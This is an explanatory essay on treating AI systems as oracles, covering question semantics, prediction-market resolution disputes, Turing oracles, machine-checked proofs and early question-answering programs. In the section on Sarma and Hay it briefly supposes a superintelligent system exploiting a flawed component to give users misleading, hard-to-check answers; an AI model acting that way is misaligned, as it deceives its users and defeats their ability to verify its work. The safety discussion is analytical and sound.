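# AI as an Oracle: What Question-Answering Machines Assume About Questions and Answers

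## What an oracle is and what makes a question answerable

In artificial intelligence, an oracle is a system whose only job is to answer people's questions correctly. A person then decides what to do with the answer. The name recalls ancient shrines where visitors put questions to a god through a priestess. *Oracle AI*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early debate, defines the term more narrowly as a superintelligent system designed only to answer questions and unable to act in the world. It credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The broader definition is more useful because most question-answering systems are far from superintelligent.

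The oracle framing is the habit of designing or judging an AI system as if it were an oracle, whether or not anyone uses the word. A company adopts this framing when it advertises its chatbot by the share of exam questions it gets right, as does anyone who types a question into a search box and takes the paragraph at the top as the answer. Treating a system this way means assuming that each question has a determinate answer, which is a single correct answer fixed by the question and the facts together.

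The idea of an oracle has taken many forms. Alan Turing imagined a device that solves problems no computer can. From 1961, programmers wrote systems that answered English questions from a database, and researchers now grade language models against an answer key. People working to keep powerful AI under control have proposed a superintelligence that only answers questions, forecasters with no incentive to influence the events they predict, and a "Scientist AI" that reports probabilities and pursues no goals. Others look inside a model for information that may be missing from its answers. The public asks the same machines for train times and for answers to moral and political questions, and search companies have begun to replace the list of pages with a single written answer.

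### Questions as sets of rival answers

Whether any of these can work depends partly on what a question is. Philosophers and linguists fairly standardly start from the view that a question sets up a choice among the propositions that count as answers to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, which Cross and Roelofsen revised in May 2026, traces this view to Charles Hamblin, who stated it in 1973.

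Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof gave the idea a stricter form in 1984. If only Paul and Nina could come, the question "Who is coming for dinner tonight?" has four complete answers: both come, only Paul comes, only Nina comes, or nobody does. Exactly one of these must be true, so they divide the possibilities into what mathematicians call a partition. In symbols, if *W* is the set of all the ways the world might be, the question divides *W* into cells *C*₁, …, *C*ₙ that do not overlap and together make up the whole of *W*. The correct answer is the cell that contains the actual world. With ten possible guests there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, cells. "Is Paul coming?" is a coarser question with only two cells, and a complete answer to the dinner question also answers it.

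On this view, an oracle finds the cell that contains the actual world. Exactly one cell does, so every question has exactly one answer. The oracle framing would need no defense if all questions were like this.

Many questions have no true direct answer because they presuppose something false. Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel (1976) defined a question's presuppositions as the statements that must be true for the question to have a true direct answer. "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" presupposes that the meeting took place. If it did not, "yes" and "no" are both wrong, and the helpful reply is that there was no meeting. Belnap and Steel call this a corrective answer and do not count it as a direct one. The yes and no cells cover only worlds in which the meeting took place, so the actual world lies outside both if there was no meeting.

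Answers can also overlap. A newer theory, inquisitive semantics, counts a response as an answer if it resolves the issue that the question raises, so it covers cases that no partition can represent. Suppose you know that exactly two of three pharmacies are open tonight, and you ask for an open one. Naming either of the two answers your question. A defender of partitions can rightly say that the complete answer is still unique, since it lists both open pharmacies and the closed one, but you need only one open pharmacy.

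Theorists also disagree about what an answer is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the question "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" Most theorists accept "Jimmy Carter was the President of the USA in 1978" as the correct answer. Pavel Tichy accepted only the bare name. On David Braun's account, "Someone over three inches tall was the President" is also correct. A machine rewarded only for correctness could therefore do very well on Braun's account by giving useless answers.

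### Six conditions

The six conditions below are a working list of what must hold for a machine to find the right answer and for the person asking to benefit from it. They draw on the theory of questions and on related work on decisions and forecasts. No single author sets them out together, and someone else might divide them differently.

1. Fixed meaning. The words have to pick out one set of rival answers. "How many calories are there in a cup of rice?" picks out two, one for dry rice and one for cooked, and the figures differ by a factor of about three.
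2. True presuppositions. The actual world has to lie somewhere in the range that the answers cover. "When does the last bus leave on Sunday?" fails in a village with no Sunday buses.
3. One correct answer. The facts have to make one of the rival answers correct and the rest incorrect. "Where can I buy stamps?" fails in a town where five shops sell them.
4. Independence from being announced. Giving an answer is itself an event, and it can move the world from one cell to another. "Which road out of the city is clear this evening?" loses its answer once every driver has heard it.
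5. Availability to the machine. The machine needs the facts, or data from which it can work them out. "Where did I leave my keys?" has a perfectly determinate answer, and a chatbot with no camera in the house cannot give it.
6. Checkability. Somebody has to be able to tell a right answer from a wrong one, or nobody can correct the machine or know when to believe it. "Is this translation faithful?" fails the test when the person asking cannot read the original and knows no one who can.

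The conditions fail in different ways. Better data and a stronger machine make more answers available, but they don't fix a question that has two meanings or a false presupposition. At most, they may help detect the problem. Rewording often does fix such questions, as when "a cup of rice" in the first example becomes "a cup of cooked rice". A failure may also not matter, depending on how the answer is used. If five shops sell stamps, that is a problem for someone marking the machine's answers against a key that lists only one of them, but not for someone who wants to post a letter.

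### What "I don't know" can hide

One possible response to the dinner question is "I don't know." Hamblin did not count this as an answer, and declining to give a direct answer is usually called abstention. But "I don't know" covers at least four situations that call for different replies.

In the simplest case, an answer exists but the speaker doesn't have it, because Nina has not phoned back. The speaker can say what kind of information would help. In another case, the question assumes that there is a dinner tonight, when the dinner is actually tomorrow. Answering "I don't know" does some harm here, because it leaves the person asking with that false belief. Where several answers are equally correct, as with the pharmacies, "I don't know" is false, and the speaker should name a pharmacy or mention that there are two.

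In the remaining situation, the facts do not settle the question. Bas van Fraassen's work on why-questions gives an example. On his account, someone who asks why a thing happened is always asking why it happened in contrast to some set of alternatives. Suppose that ten people have untreated syphilis and that one of them, John, develops paresis, a complication that strikes some such patients purely by chance. If the process really is random, medical research cannot explain why John developed paresis and the other nine did not, because nothing favored John. But if the question is why John developed it and Bill and Sarah, who never had syphilis, did not, the answer is that only John had the disease.

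The question about the other nine also has a false presupposition by Belnap and Steel's definition, because it assumes that something singled John out. Van Fraassen instead holds that the question does not arise if John never had paresis, but that it arises and has no answer if he had it by chance. The distinction matters in practice because a mistaken belief about John's diagnosis is easy to correct from the records, while finding that there was no reason is a substantial discovery about the disease. Theories of vagueness differ on where borderline cases of ordinary words belong in this scheme, and theories of disagreement differ on whether two people can disagree without either being in error.

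### The clarity test and Zelensky's suit

Decision analysts, who help organizations choose under uncertainty, use a quick check called the clarity test to find out whether a question is defined well enough to have an answer. Ron Howard's *Decision Analysis* (1988) recommends it as a check that "we know what we are talking about." The test uses an imaginary clairvoyant who knows every fact, past and future, and can read tomorrow's newspapers and the dial of every instrument, but has no judgment. A question fails if she would have to ask what it meant before answering.

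The test rules out many questions because the clairvoyant lacks judgment. A Stanford teaching slide, *Clarity Test*, describes the idea as "knowable in principle" and lists sample variables including the price of gasoline in cents per gallon and a user's personality, either dominant or submissive. The clairvoyant can report the price once someone has named the pump and the day. She can't classify people as dominant or submissive without a rule for doing so, which the two labels don't supply. She also can't provide probabilities, a point that Howard took up again in *Response to Comments on Howard (2004)*. If asked for the chance of rain, she can only say whether it will rain. The test also assumes she already knows what a real machine would have to find out, so a question can pass it and still be hopeless in practice.

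A bet about clothes illustrates the test. Polymarket is a website where people trade shares in the possible answers to questions about events. Shares in the winning answer pay out and the others become worthless, so somebody has to declare a winner. When users contest a result, the decision goes to UMA, a blockchain protocol whose token holders vote on it. People in the business aptly call such a system an oracle.

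On May 22, 2025, a market opened on whether Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, would wear a suit before July. He had made a point of wearing military-style clothes during the war. Under the rule, reproduced in Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?*, "Yes" would win if authentic pictures of him in a suit were both taken and released between May 22 and June 30. The rule did not define a suit, and it named "a consensus of credible reporting" as the resolution source.

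On June 24 Zelensky came to the NATO summit in The Hague in a black blazer, a collared shirt and suit trousers, without a tie. Most outlets that covered his appearance called the outfit a suit, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute*. But in an earlier market, UMA's voters had decided that a similar outfit from May was not a suit.

Three votes followed. According to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*, "No suit yet" took 92.74 percent of the voting power in the dispute of June 25 and 93.76 percent in the dispute of June 30. In the last dispute, of July 4, "No suit" took 93.25 percent and "Yes" took 5.44 percent. The market closed at "No" on July 8. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* describes a first resolution of "yes" on July 1 that voters later reversed. However, "Yes" won none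 of the three votes, and *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that users proposed and disputed both answers, so the early "yes" was most likely a proposal that failed when challenged.

Trading totaled $242 million. By The Defiant's count, more than 57 percent of it took place in the last six days, after the period for wearing the suit had ended. The photographs were already public, so the late traders were betting on the ruling.

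Even with the tailor's pattern, every photograph and every newspaper article, the clairvoyant would still have to ask whether the market's author meant the garment itself or what the press called it. DL News reported that Calvin Hamilton, a member of the UMA community, argued on Discord that the criteria "ask if the media believes it is a suit," in which case the coverage pointed to "Yes." His opponents looked at the clothes and at the ruling on the May outfit, and said "No." The answer is unclear even if the question is about the garment. A menswear expert told Wired that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit, but that most people would not think of it as one. Zelensky's own promise to wear a suit after the war doesn't settle the matter either, because the Ukrainian word he used, *kostium*, also covers uniforms and coordinated outfits, as Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview*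 points out.

The 93 percent vote does not supply the missing definition of a suit. UMA penalizes voters who end up in the minority, so each has reason to guess what the others will say, and the May ruling was an obvious guide. The result is good evidence of what voters expected of one another but weak evidence of what counts as a suit. Only 0.02 percent of the vote went to "Unknown / 50-50," the last ballot's option for a question without a clear answer. Traders alleged that large token holders had rigged the result. The Defiant found no proof of that, and Hart Lambur, UMA's co-founder, denied it, but even honest voters would have had no definition to apply.

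In a Polymarket dispute from March 2025, by contrast, the question had a determinate answer and the oracle returned the wrong one. The market, which had about $7 million in trading, was on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April, and it paid out "Yes" although no qualifying agreement existed. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, design a voting scheme that makes it unprofitable to force such a result. They say the scheme does not cover the suit market, because it takes money from voters who depart from the correct outcome, and that penalty is undefined when there is no unique correct outcome.

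Such questions seem to be rare. Wen and colleagues found 558 disputed events among the 140,582 on Polymarket in October 2025, or 0.4 percent, which favors the oracle framing. Most disputes are also fairly routine. Of 3,323 UMA votes that Liu and colleagues collected, 54 percent ended in "too early," meaning that someone had proposed an answer before the rules allowed one, and only 2 percent ended in "unknown." The 2 percent probably understates the share of questions without a determinate answer, since the suit market itself resolved to "No."

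Liu and colleagues recommend clearer wording, named data sources, cutoff times and rules for edge cases. A question about how many of ten listed newspapers would print the word "suit" would easily have passed the clarity test, but it is hard to know in advance which words need attention. Wen and colleagues gave four language models the rules of 549 markets that users later disputed and 549 that they did not, and asked which were which. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Newer models may do better, but Wen and colleagues attribute disputes mainly to what happens after the rules are written, such as conflicting reports or facts that are still changing. For example, traders had bet more than $59 million on whether Polymarket's American platform would launch before the end of 2025. After the company quietly opened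 the platform to a small group of testers in November, as Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reported, the traders disagreed about the meaning of "live."

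## Mathematical questions, from Turing's oracle to machine-checked proofs

Computer science took the word "oracle" from Turing's doctoral thesis, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938, published 1939). Turing was interested in statements of the form "this simple calculation gives 0 for infinitely many whole numbers", which he called number-theoretic. "There are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two" is one example, because the calculation for *x* can give 0 if *x* and *x* + 2 are both prime, and 1 otherwise. Turing noted that Fermat's Last Theorem can be put in this form, and he showed that the Riemann hypothesis can too.

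He then supposed that a machine had some unspecified means of settling such statements, "a kind of oracle as it were." The machine follows an ordinary table of instructions until it enters a special state. It then moves to one state if the statement marked on its tape is true and to another if it is false, and continues calculating.

Modern textbooks use a simpler version, in which the oracle is any fixed set *A* of whole numbers. The machine can write down a number and receive a correct yes or no, in a single step, on whether it belongs to *A*. If *A* consists of the code numbers of all true number-theoretic statements, this is Turing's own oracle.

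The definition does not specify where the answers come from. Turing said only that the oracle "cannot be a machine," since he had proved in 1936 that no machine can settle all questions of this kind. The answers are correct by definition, so a device that answers wrongly about *A* is a perfect oracle for some other set, not a faulty oracle for *A*.

The stipulation is harmless in mathematics, where people use oracles mainly to compare problems. If a machine with an oracle for *A* could decide membership in *B*, then *B* is no harder than *A*. Oracles also show that some methods of proof cannot work. The P versus NP problem asks, roughly, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop* (2026) notes that some oracles make the answer yes and others no, so an argument that works the same way with every oracle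 can't settle the problem.

### What a machine with an oracle still cannot decide

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. No ordinary program can do this correctly in every case. A machine with an oracle for the halting problem can find out whether any ordinary program stops, but it can't always find out whether a program that consults the same oracle stops.

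To see why, suppose that it could. Then there would be an oracle-using program *H* that takes the code of any oracle-using program *p* and any input *n*, and reports correctly whether *p* stops on *n*. From *H* we can build another program, *D*:

1. *D* takes the code of a program *p* as its input.
2. It uses *H* to find out whether *p* stops when given its own code.
3. If *H* reports that *p* stops, *D* goes into an endless loop. If *H* reports that *p* runs forever, *D* stops.

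*D* also consults the oracle, through *H*, so it has a code *d* that *H* can take as input. When *D* runs on *d*, it stops if *H* outputs that it runs forever, and runs forever if *H* outputs that it stops. Either way *H* is wrong, so no such *H* exists.

Turing's own version concerns machines that print endless strings of digits, and it uses the same trick of changing the *n*th digit printed by the *n*th machine. The oracle correctly answers questions about ordinary programs, but adding it to a machine creates new programs that it was never defined to cover. A stronger oracle covers those but not the programs that use the stronger oracle itself, and every further oracle has the same limit.

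Any actual program with an oracle still either stops or doesn't. In terms of the six conditions, the question of whether it stops has one correct answer, but that answer is not available to the machine.

### Checking an answer without trusting its source

No real machine is correct by definition, but in mathematics a machine can supply a proof with its answer, and someone who distrusts the machine can check the proof. This makes mathematics the subject that best suits the oracle framing. Finding a proof may take decades, but checking one that is fully written out is routine work that a fairly small program can do. In Lean, a widely used system for this, people or AI models write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and the core program, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps.

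The invariant subspace problem shows how much this can achieve. A rotation of a globe moves almost every point, but it maps the line through the poles onto itself. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space similarly maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space. A Hilbert space is a kind of space that has lengths and angles and may have infinitely many dimensions. "Bounded" means the operator stretches nothing by more than a fixed factor, and "closed" means the subspace contains all its limit points.

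In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace, but on Banach spaces, which have lengths but need not have angles. In 2023 Enflo and Charles Neville each posted a preprint arguing that such a subspace always exists for operators on a Hilbert space. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a counterexample that its model Claude had found, with a proof in Lean, so the subspace does not always exist and both preprints are wrong.

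An outside group has checked Anthropic's claim. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how the group rebuilt the proof from its source files and ran it through three separate checkers. The group traced the 55,855 definitions and lemmas the results depend on, and found no gaps and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

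Using several checkers is sensible because a checker can have bugs. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published a bogus short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean marked as correct (*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The bug behind this affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The audit used 4.34.1, which was released after the fix.

### What the checker does not certify

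A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the question people meant to ask. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* give an example in which the informal claim is that every prime above 2 is odd. The formal theorem has a plausible name but states that if *p* is prime and *p* equals 4, then *p* is odd. Lean accepts the proof because no number meets both conditions, so the theorem is true but doesn't establish the informal claim.

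The answer to the invariant subspace problem depends on the word "closed." Without it, an invariant subspace always exists. Applying the operator repeatedly to any nonzero point and collecting all finite combinations of the results gives a subspace that the operator maps into itself and that is too small to fill the whole space. A formal statement without "closed" would therefore have posed a much easier question with the opposite answer. Go Check Yourself unfolded the definitions to confirm that the space was a Hilbert space and the subspaces were closed, and also tested deleting the word, which made Lean reject the proof.

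This kind of reading is easier when the statement is short or people have already agreed on it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a team of AI agents wrote a Lean proof of the theorem in just under two weeks. A program then confirmed that the statement they had proved matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so nobody has to read the proof's 13 million lines to know what it proves.

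The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis needed more care. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of *n* on-off switches satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, the hypothesis is that, for some constant *c* > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm, found by its AI, that needs only about 2^(*O*(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)). For large enough *n*, that exponent is smaller than *cn* however small *c* is, so the hypothesis is false.

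OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower running time, with (log log *n*)² where the paper has log log *n*. The slower time refutes the hypothesis just as well, but anyone citing the faster time must rely on the written argument. Anthropic published its own refutation and warned in its notes that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says," as quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). That file contains the statement, and Anthropic kept it short so that a person could compare it with the paper.

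Even a faithful formal statement may not answer what a person wants to know. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider confirms that OpenAI's formal statement expresses the intended result, with the slower running time. But he calculates from the paper's settings that the algorithm behind the faster bound tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store such an input. An airline that asks whether it can now schedule its crews faster should be told no, although the theorem is correct.

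The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up," meaning that the flow becomes infinitely fast at some point. One version in the institute's problem statement allows an outside force to act on the fluid. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof of blow-up that uses a very contrived force. According to Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, the proof settles the problem as the institute wrote it, but most experts had in mind a fluid with no such force. Three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method can't work without one. "The most important problem is unsolved," said Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago. A checker could not have caught this mismatch between the official wording and what the experts cared about.

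A machine-checked proof can differ from the written proof that people read. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate a false argument for a true claim into Lean. The claim was that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1, and the argument wrongly factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The model produced a valid proof with the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), so Lean's approval confirmed the claim but not the original argument. The paper also reports similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work, including an estimate that needs four extra derivatives in the written paper and five in the Lean version.

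Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities of written mathematics is, in general, harder than the halting problem and lies above every level of the hierarchy of oracles. Their result concerns all possible texts, so a mathematician can still read one short statement and see that it is the right one. But it does rule out a program that could do this in every case.

### The proposal to build mathematical oracles

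Well before these results, some AI safety researchers saw mathematics as a good place to build oracles. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) distinguished a superintelligence that only answers questions from a "domain-specific oracle," a component that a larger system consults about one subject. They thought consumer question-answering products were poor models for either, because the underlying technology varied widely and kept changing. They proposed starting with computer algebra systems such as Mathematica and Maple, which solve equations and work out integrals.

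These systems look like oracles, but they make mistakes. A system asked to solve an equation like (*x* − 1)²/(*x* − 1) = 0 may first simplify the left side to *x* − 1 and then return *x* = 1, where the original expression is 0/0 and has no value. Mathematica gives the integral of *xⁿ* as *xⁿ*⁺¹/(*n* + 1), which is undefined at *n* = −1, where the correct answer is the logarithm of *x*. Sarma and Hay blame these errors on how such systems are built, as large collections of algorithms behind a single interface, with no shared and exact account of what an expression means.

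Theorem provers have such an account, but in 2017 they were slow to use and weak at algebra. The proposal was to combine the two. One of the paper's examples is a proof that *n*⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for every whole number *n* from 5 upward. The prover Isabelle sets up the induction, which Maple can't do, and Maple expands (*n* + 1)⁵, which Isabelle does badly.

How far to trust the result depends on how the prover and the algebra system are connected. If the prover accepts the algebra system's output without checking it, one wrong simplification can invalidate the proof. The safest design builds the algebra inside the prover, so that the prover verifies every simplification, but that would mean redoing the many hundreds of person-years of work in existing algebra systems. As an easier measure, Sarma and Hay suggest flagging each step that relies on computer algebra and attaching a rough level of confidence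 to it.

They worried about such small errors because a superintelligent system might exploit a flawed component to give its user misleading answers that are hard to check. That danger remains speculative. Their engineering advice has held up better, although not quite in the form they expected. General-purpose language models now do much of the work they assigned to computer algebra, and Lean checks the output. The models are at least as opaque as the consumer products Sarma and Hay set aside, but this matters little for a formal proof, because Lean's check doesn't depend on how the model found the proof.

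### The continuum hypothesis

Every question in this section so far has had an answer, even where no machine could find it. Turing's thesis also contains a short section, labeled "a digression," on the continuum hypothesis, a question that may not have an answer.

Georg Cantor used an earlier version of the diagonal argument above to prove that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, although both are infinite. In 1878 he conjectured that no size lies in between, meaning that every infinite set of real numbers can be paired off with either the whole numbers or all the reals. In symbols, the conjecture is 2^ℵ₀ = ℵ₁, where ℵ₀ is the size of the set of whole numbers and ℵ₁ is the next infinite size.

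The standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, don't settle this. In 1938 Kurt Gödel described a universe containing only sets that can be defined in stages from earlier ones, and showed that the axioms and the hypothesis both hold there. In 1963 Paul Cohen invented a technique called forcing, which enlarges a universe of sets, and used it to add so many real numbers that the hypothesis fails. So if the axioms are consistent, they can neither refute nor prove the hypothesis. Jesse Michael Han and Floris van Doorn (2020) wrote a proof of this independence in Lean, so a machine has checked it.

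Independence alone doesn't make a question indeterminate. Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson (2016) wrote out a Turing machine with fewer than 8,000 states whose behavior ZFC cannot settle, assuming that a somewhat stronger theory is consistent. Most mathematicians would say that the machine either stops or doesn't, and Turing's oracle could report which. The oracle couldn't settle the continuum hypothesis in this way. Forcing can make the hypothesis true or false but never changes whether a number-theoretic statement is true, so ZFC can't prove the hypothesis equivalent to any question that Turing's oracle answers.

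Solomon Feferman doubted that there is any fact about the continuum hypothesis to report. In *Is the Continuum Hypothesis a Definite Mathematical Problem?* (2011), he accepted that the idea of the whole numbers is clear enough that every question about them has an answer. But the hypothesis depends on the idea of an arbitrary subset of an infinite set, which needs no rule for choosing its members. He thought this idea was inherently vague and that any attempt to make it precise would replace arbitrary subsets with some narrower kind.

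Feferman also proposed a formal test, using a system that applies ordinary logic to collections it treats as definite but does not assume elsewhere that every statement is either true or false. He conjectured that this system can't prove "the continuum hypothesis is true or it is false," even if it treats the real numbers as a definite collection. Michael Rathjen proved the conjecture in 2016. A skeptic can fairly object that the result depends on which collections the system treats as definite. The system could prove the statement if it also treated the collection of all sets of real numbers as definite, but whether that collection is definite is the very question Feferman and his opponents disagree about.

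Joel David Hamkins objects to the search for a single answer for a different reason. In *The Set-Theoretic Multiverse* (2012), he argues that there are many concepts of set, each with its own universe, and that the continuum hypothesis holds in some universes and fails in others. On this view the question is already settled, because set theorists know in great detail how to get from any universe to one where the hypothesis holds or one where it fails.

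Hamkins thinks this experience makes it unrealistic to hope, as mathematicians traditionally have, for a new axiom that is obviously true and decides the matter. Mathematicians know universes on both sides very well, so an axiom that excluded either side would not look obvious. His example is a principle that Chris Freiling put forward in 1986. Freiling imagined assigning to each real number a countable set of reals, meaning one no larger than the set of whole numbers, and throwing two darts at the number line. A countable set is so small that each dart should miss the set assigned to the other. So for any such assignment, it seems, there must be two numbers outside each other's sets. Given the other axioms, this implies that the continuum hypothesis is false. Most mathematicians responded by distrusting the intuition about darts.

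Realists, who think that the continuum hypothesis is either true or false, reply that incomplete axioms are no evidence of an incomplete reality. Gödel took this position in 1947 and thought that new axioms, even if they weren't obvious, could earn acceptance through their consequences, much as a physical theory does. Axioms asserting the existence of very large infinite sets are a good precedent. They have settled old questions about definable sets of real numbers that ZFC leaves open, and many set theorists accept the results. But they don't decide the continuum hypothesis, and the leading candidates to do so conflict. Martin's Maximum, which says roughly that the universe of sets already contains much of what forcing could add, implies that the hypothesis is false. V = Ultimate-L, an axiom that Hugh Woodin has developed, implies that it is true. Realists can say that at most one of these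 axioms is right, but they have no agreed way to find out which.

Mathematical realists hold that the continuum hypothesis is either true or false. If they are right, the correct reply from an oracle asked about it is a plain yes or no, but that reply would be hard to use because no proof from the standard axioms could support it. The oracle would do better to offer a new axiom and reasons for believing it. A proof checker could then verify that the answer follows from the axiom, but people would have to judge the axiom for themselves.

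On Feferman's view, both "yes" and "no" are wrong, and "I don't know" wrongly suggests that there is something to know. The oracle should explain that the question relies on an idea too vague to determine an answer. On Hamkins's view, the oracle should ask which concept of set the person has in mind, or explain that the answer is yes in Gödel's pared-down universe and no under Martin's Maximum.

All of them could accept the reply that the hypothesis is independent of ZFC if ZFC is consistent, and anyone can check that with Han and van Doorn's proof. But that reply is about the axioms, and a realist who wanted to know how many real numbers there are would still not have an answer.

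## Question answering over databases, from 1961 to the early 1980s

People who build a database choose which facts to store and which words a question may contain, so they can arrange for nearly every question the program accepts to have an answer. *Baseball* (1961), by Green, Wolf and colleagues, describes an early program of this kind. BASEBALL ran at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and answered questions in ordinary English about one season of the American League. For each game it stored the month, day, place, teams and scores.

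### One question through BASEBALL

A question such as "Where did the Red Sox play on July 7?" enters the computer on punched cards and goes through five stages.

1. The program looks up each word in a dictionary. "Red Sox" means Team = Red Sox, and "where" means Place = ?, an unknown place. Words such as "the," "did" and "play" have no meaning of their own. The program prints any word it can't find.
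2. It parses the question. Working backward from the end, it brackets the noun phrases and prepositional phrases, which gives "Where did [the Red Sox] play (on [July 7])?" It also looks for a question word, and treats the question as a yes-or-no question if there is none.
3. It combines the meanings into a specification list of attributes and values: Place = ?, Team = Red Sox, Month = July, Day = 7. Some words change other entries at this stage. "Beat," for example, marks one team as the winner and the other as the loser.
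4. It compares the list with the stored games, which are arranged like an outline, by month and then by place. A game matches if it agrees with every item on the list, and a question mark matches anything. In the paper's sample record, the Red Sox beat the Yankees 5–3 in Boston on July 7, so that game matches.
5. It prints what it found, as an outline and not as a sentence. Here the answer is Boston.

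Some questions need more than one search. For "On how many days in July did eight teams play?", the program first lists the teams that played on each day in July and counts them. It then searches this new list for days with a count of eight, and counts those days.

Green and colleagues kept the program simple by limiting questions to one clause and banning the words "and," "or," "not," "most" and "highest." They also banned questions about sequences, such as six wins in a row. They meant to lift these restrictions later, but the restrictions also prevented much ambiguity. By their count, "Did the Red Sox win most of their games in July?" has five meaningful readings, including whether the team won more than half of its July games and whether more than half of its wins for the season came in July. They suggested that a later program might answer all five versions or ask the user to choose.

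BASEBALL meets the six conditions unusually well. The specification list fixes what a question means, and the user can read the printed list to see whether the program has interpreted the question correctly. The games are over, so announcing a result can't change it, and anyone could check the score in an old newspaper. The program also prints every matching answer, so the one correct response to "Where did the Red Sox play in July?" is a list of every city where they played.

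Green and colleagues pointed out that many possible specification lists are nonsense, "but all can be answered." An answer in this sense is whatever the program prints when the search ends. If no game matches, it prints NO for a yes-or-no question and NO DATA for any other. Someone who asks which team the Red Sox lost to on July 7 will get NO DATA, because the Red Sox won. The reply would be the same if they had not played that day, or if nobody had entered the game into the database.

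### LUNAR and questions as programs

BASEBALL turned a question into a pattern and looked for games that fit it. William Woods wanted a method that would work however a database arranged its facts. In *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* (1978), Woods explains that he started from the philosophical idea that the meaning of a sentence lies in the conditions under which it is true. He wrote those conditions as procedures that a computer could run, an approach he called procedural semantics. The meaning of a question is then a small program that produces the answer when run on the data.

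Woods developed the method for airline schedules in his 1967 thesis. To show that it was general, he then applied it to the grammar his own system used to parse sentences, a data structure nobody had designed for answering questions. Users could ask how many paths led from one point in the grammar to another, although the grammar stored only the individual steps.

The best-known system of this kind was LUNAR, which Woods and his colleagues built for NASA to answer questions about the chemistry of the Apollo 11 moon rocks. It had a dictionary of about 3,500 words and a table of 13,000 chemical analyses. A geologist could ask "What is the average concentration of aluminum in high-alkali rocks?" without knowing that the table listed aluminum as AL2O3 and the rocks as TYPEAS. LUNAR parsed the sentence, translated it into a program that would find the relevant analyses and average them, and ran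 the program on the table.

In a 1971 demonstration, an early version of LUNAR answered 78 percent of questions correctly. Another 12 percent failed because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in the dictionary, and 10 percent because of serious problems in parsing or interpretation. This was a good result, since the users had no instructions on how to phrase their questions. But the questions had to be about the contents of the database and could not include comparatives. The test measured how well LUNAR understood questions it had the data to answer, but not how many of a working geologist's questions would meet those restrictions. Woods acknowledged that the system never had a full trial in everyday use.

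Turning a question into a procedure makes its meaning exact, but the user may have had a different procedure in mind. If chemists have analyzed one rock five times and another once, averaging over analyses gives a different figure from averaging over rocks. A program has to do one or the other, and the user can't tell which from the number it prints.

### Cordell Green and answers from proofs

At the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), Cordell Green built systems that could deduce answers from general rules. He wrote the first two, QA1 and QA2, with Bertram Raphael. Green and Raphael's *The use of theorem-proving techniques in question-answering systems* (1968) describes both, and Green's *Theorem-Proving by Resolution as a Basis for Question-Answering Systems* (1969) describes their successor, QA3. The user entered facts as axioms in formal logic and a question as a theorem to prove.

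QA2 and QA3 use resolution, a method that proves a statement by assuming the opposite and deriving a contradiction. Suppose QA3 has the facts that Smith is a man and that every man is an animal, and the user asks "Who is an animal?"

1. QA3 assumes that nothing is an animal, or ¬Animal(*y*) for every *y*. It attaches a label, Answer(*y*), to keep track of what replaces *y*.
2. Every man is an animal, so on this assumption nothing is a man. This gives ¬Man(*x*), with the label Answer(*x*).
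3. But Smith is a man, which contradicts step 2 when *x* is Smith. The label has become Answer(Smith), and QA3 prints "YES, *y* = Smith."

The label records which object produced the contradiction but plays no part in the reasoning, so the answer is a by-product of the proof.

This method can also answer a question when the facts leave more than one possibility open. If the user states that either Smith or Jones is at work and asks whether anyone is, QA3 replies "YES, *x* = Smith or *x* = Jones." Green and Raphael told QA2 that John was at home, at SRI or at the airport, and asked where he was. It listed all three places, the most specific answer the facts supported.

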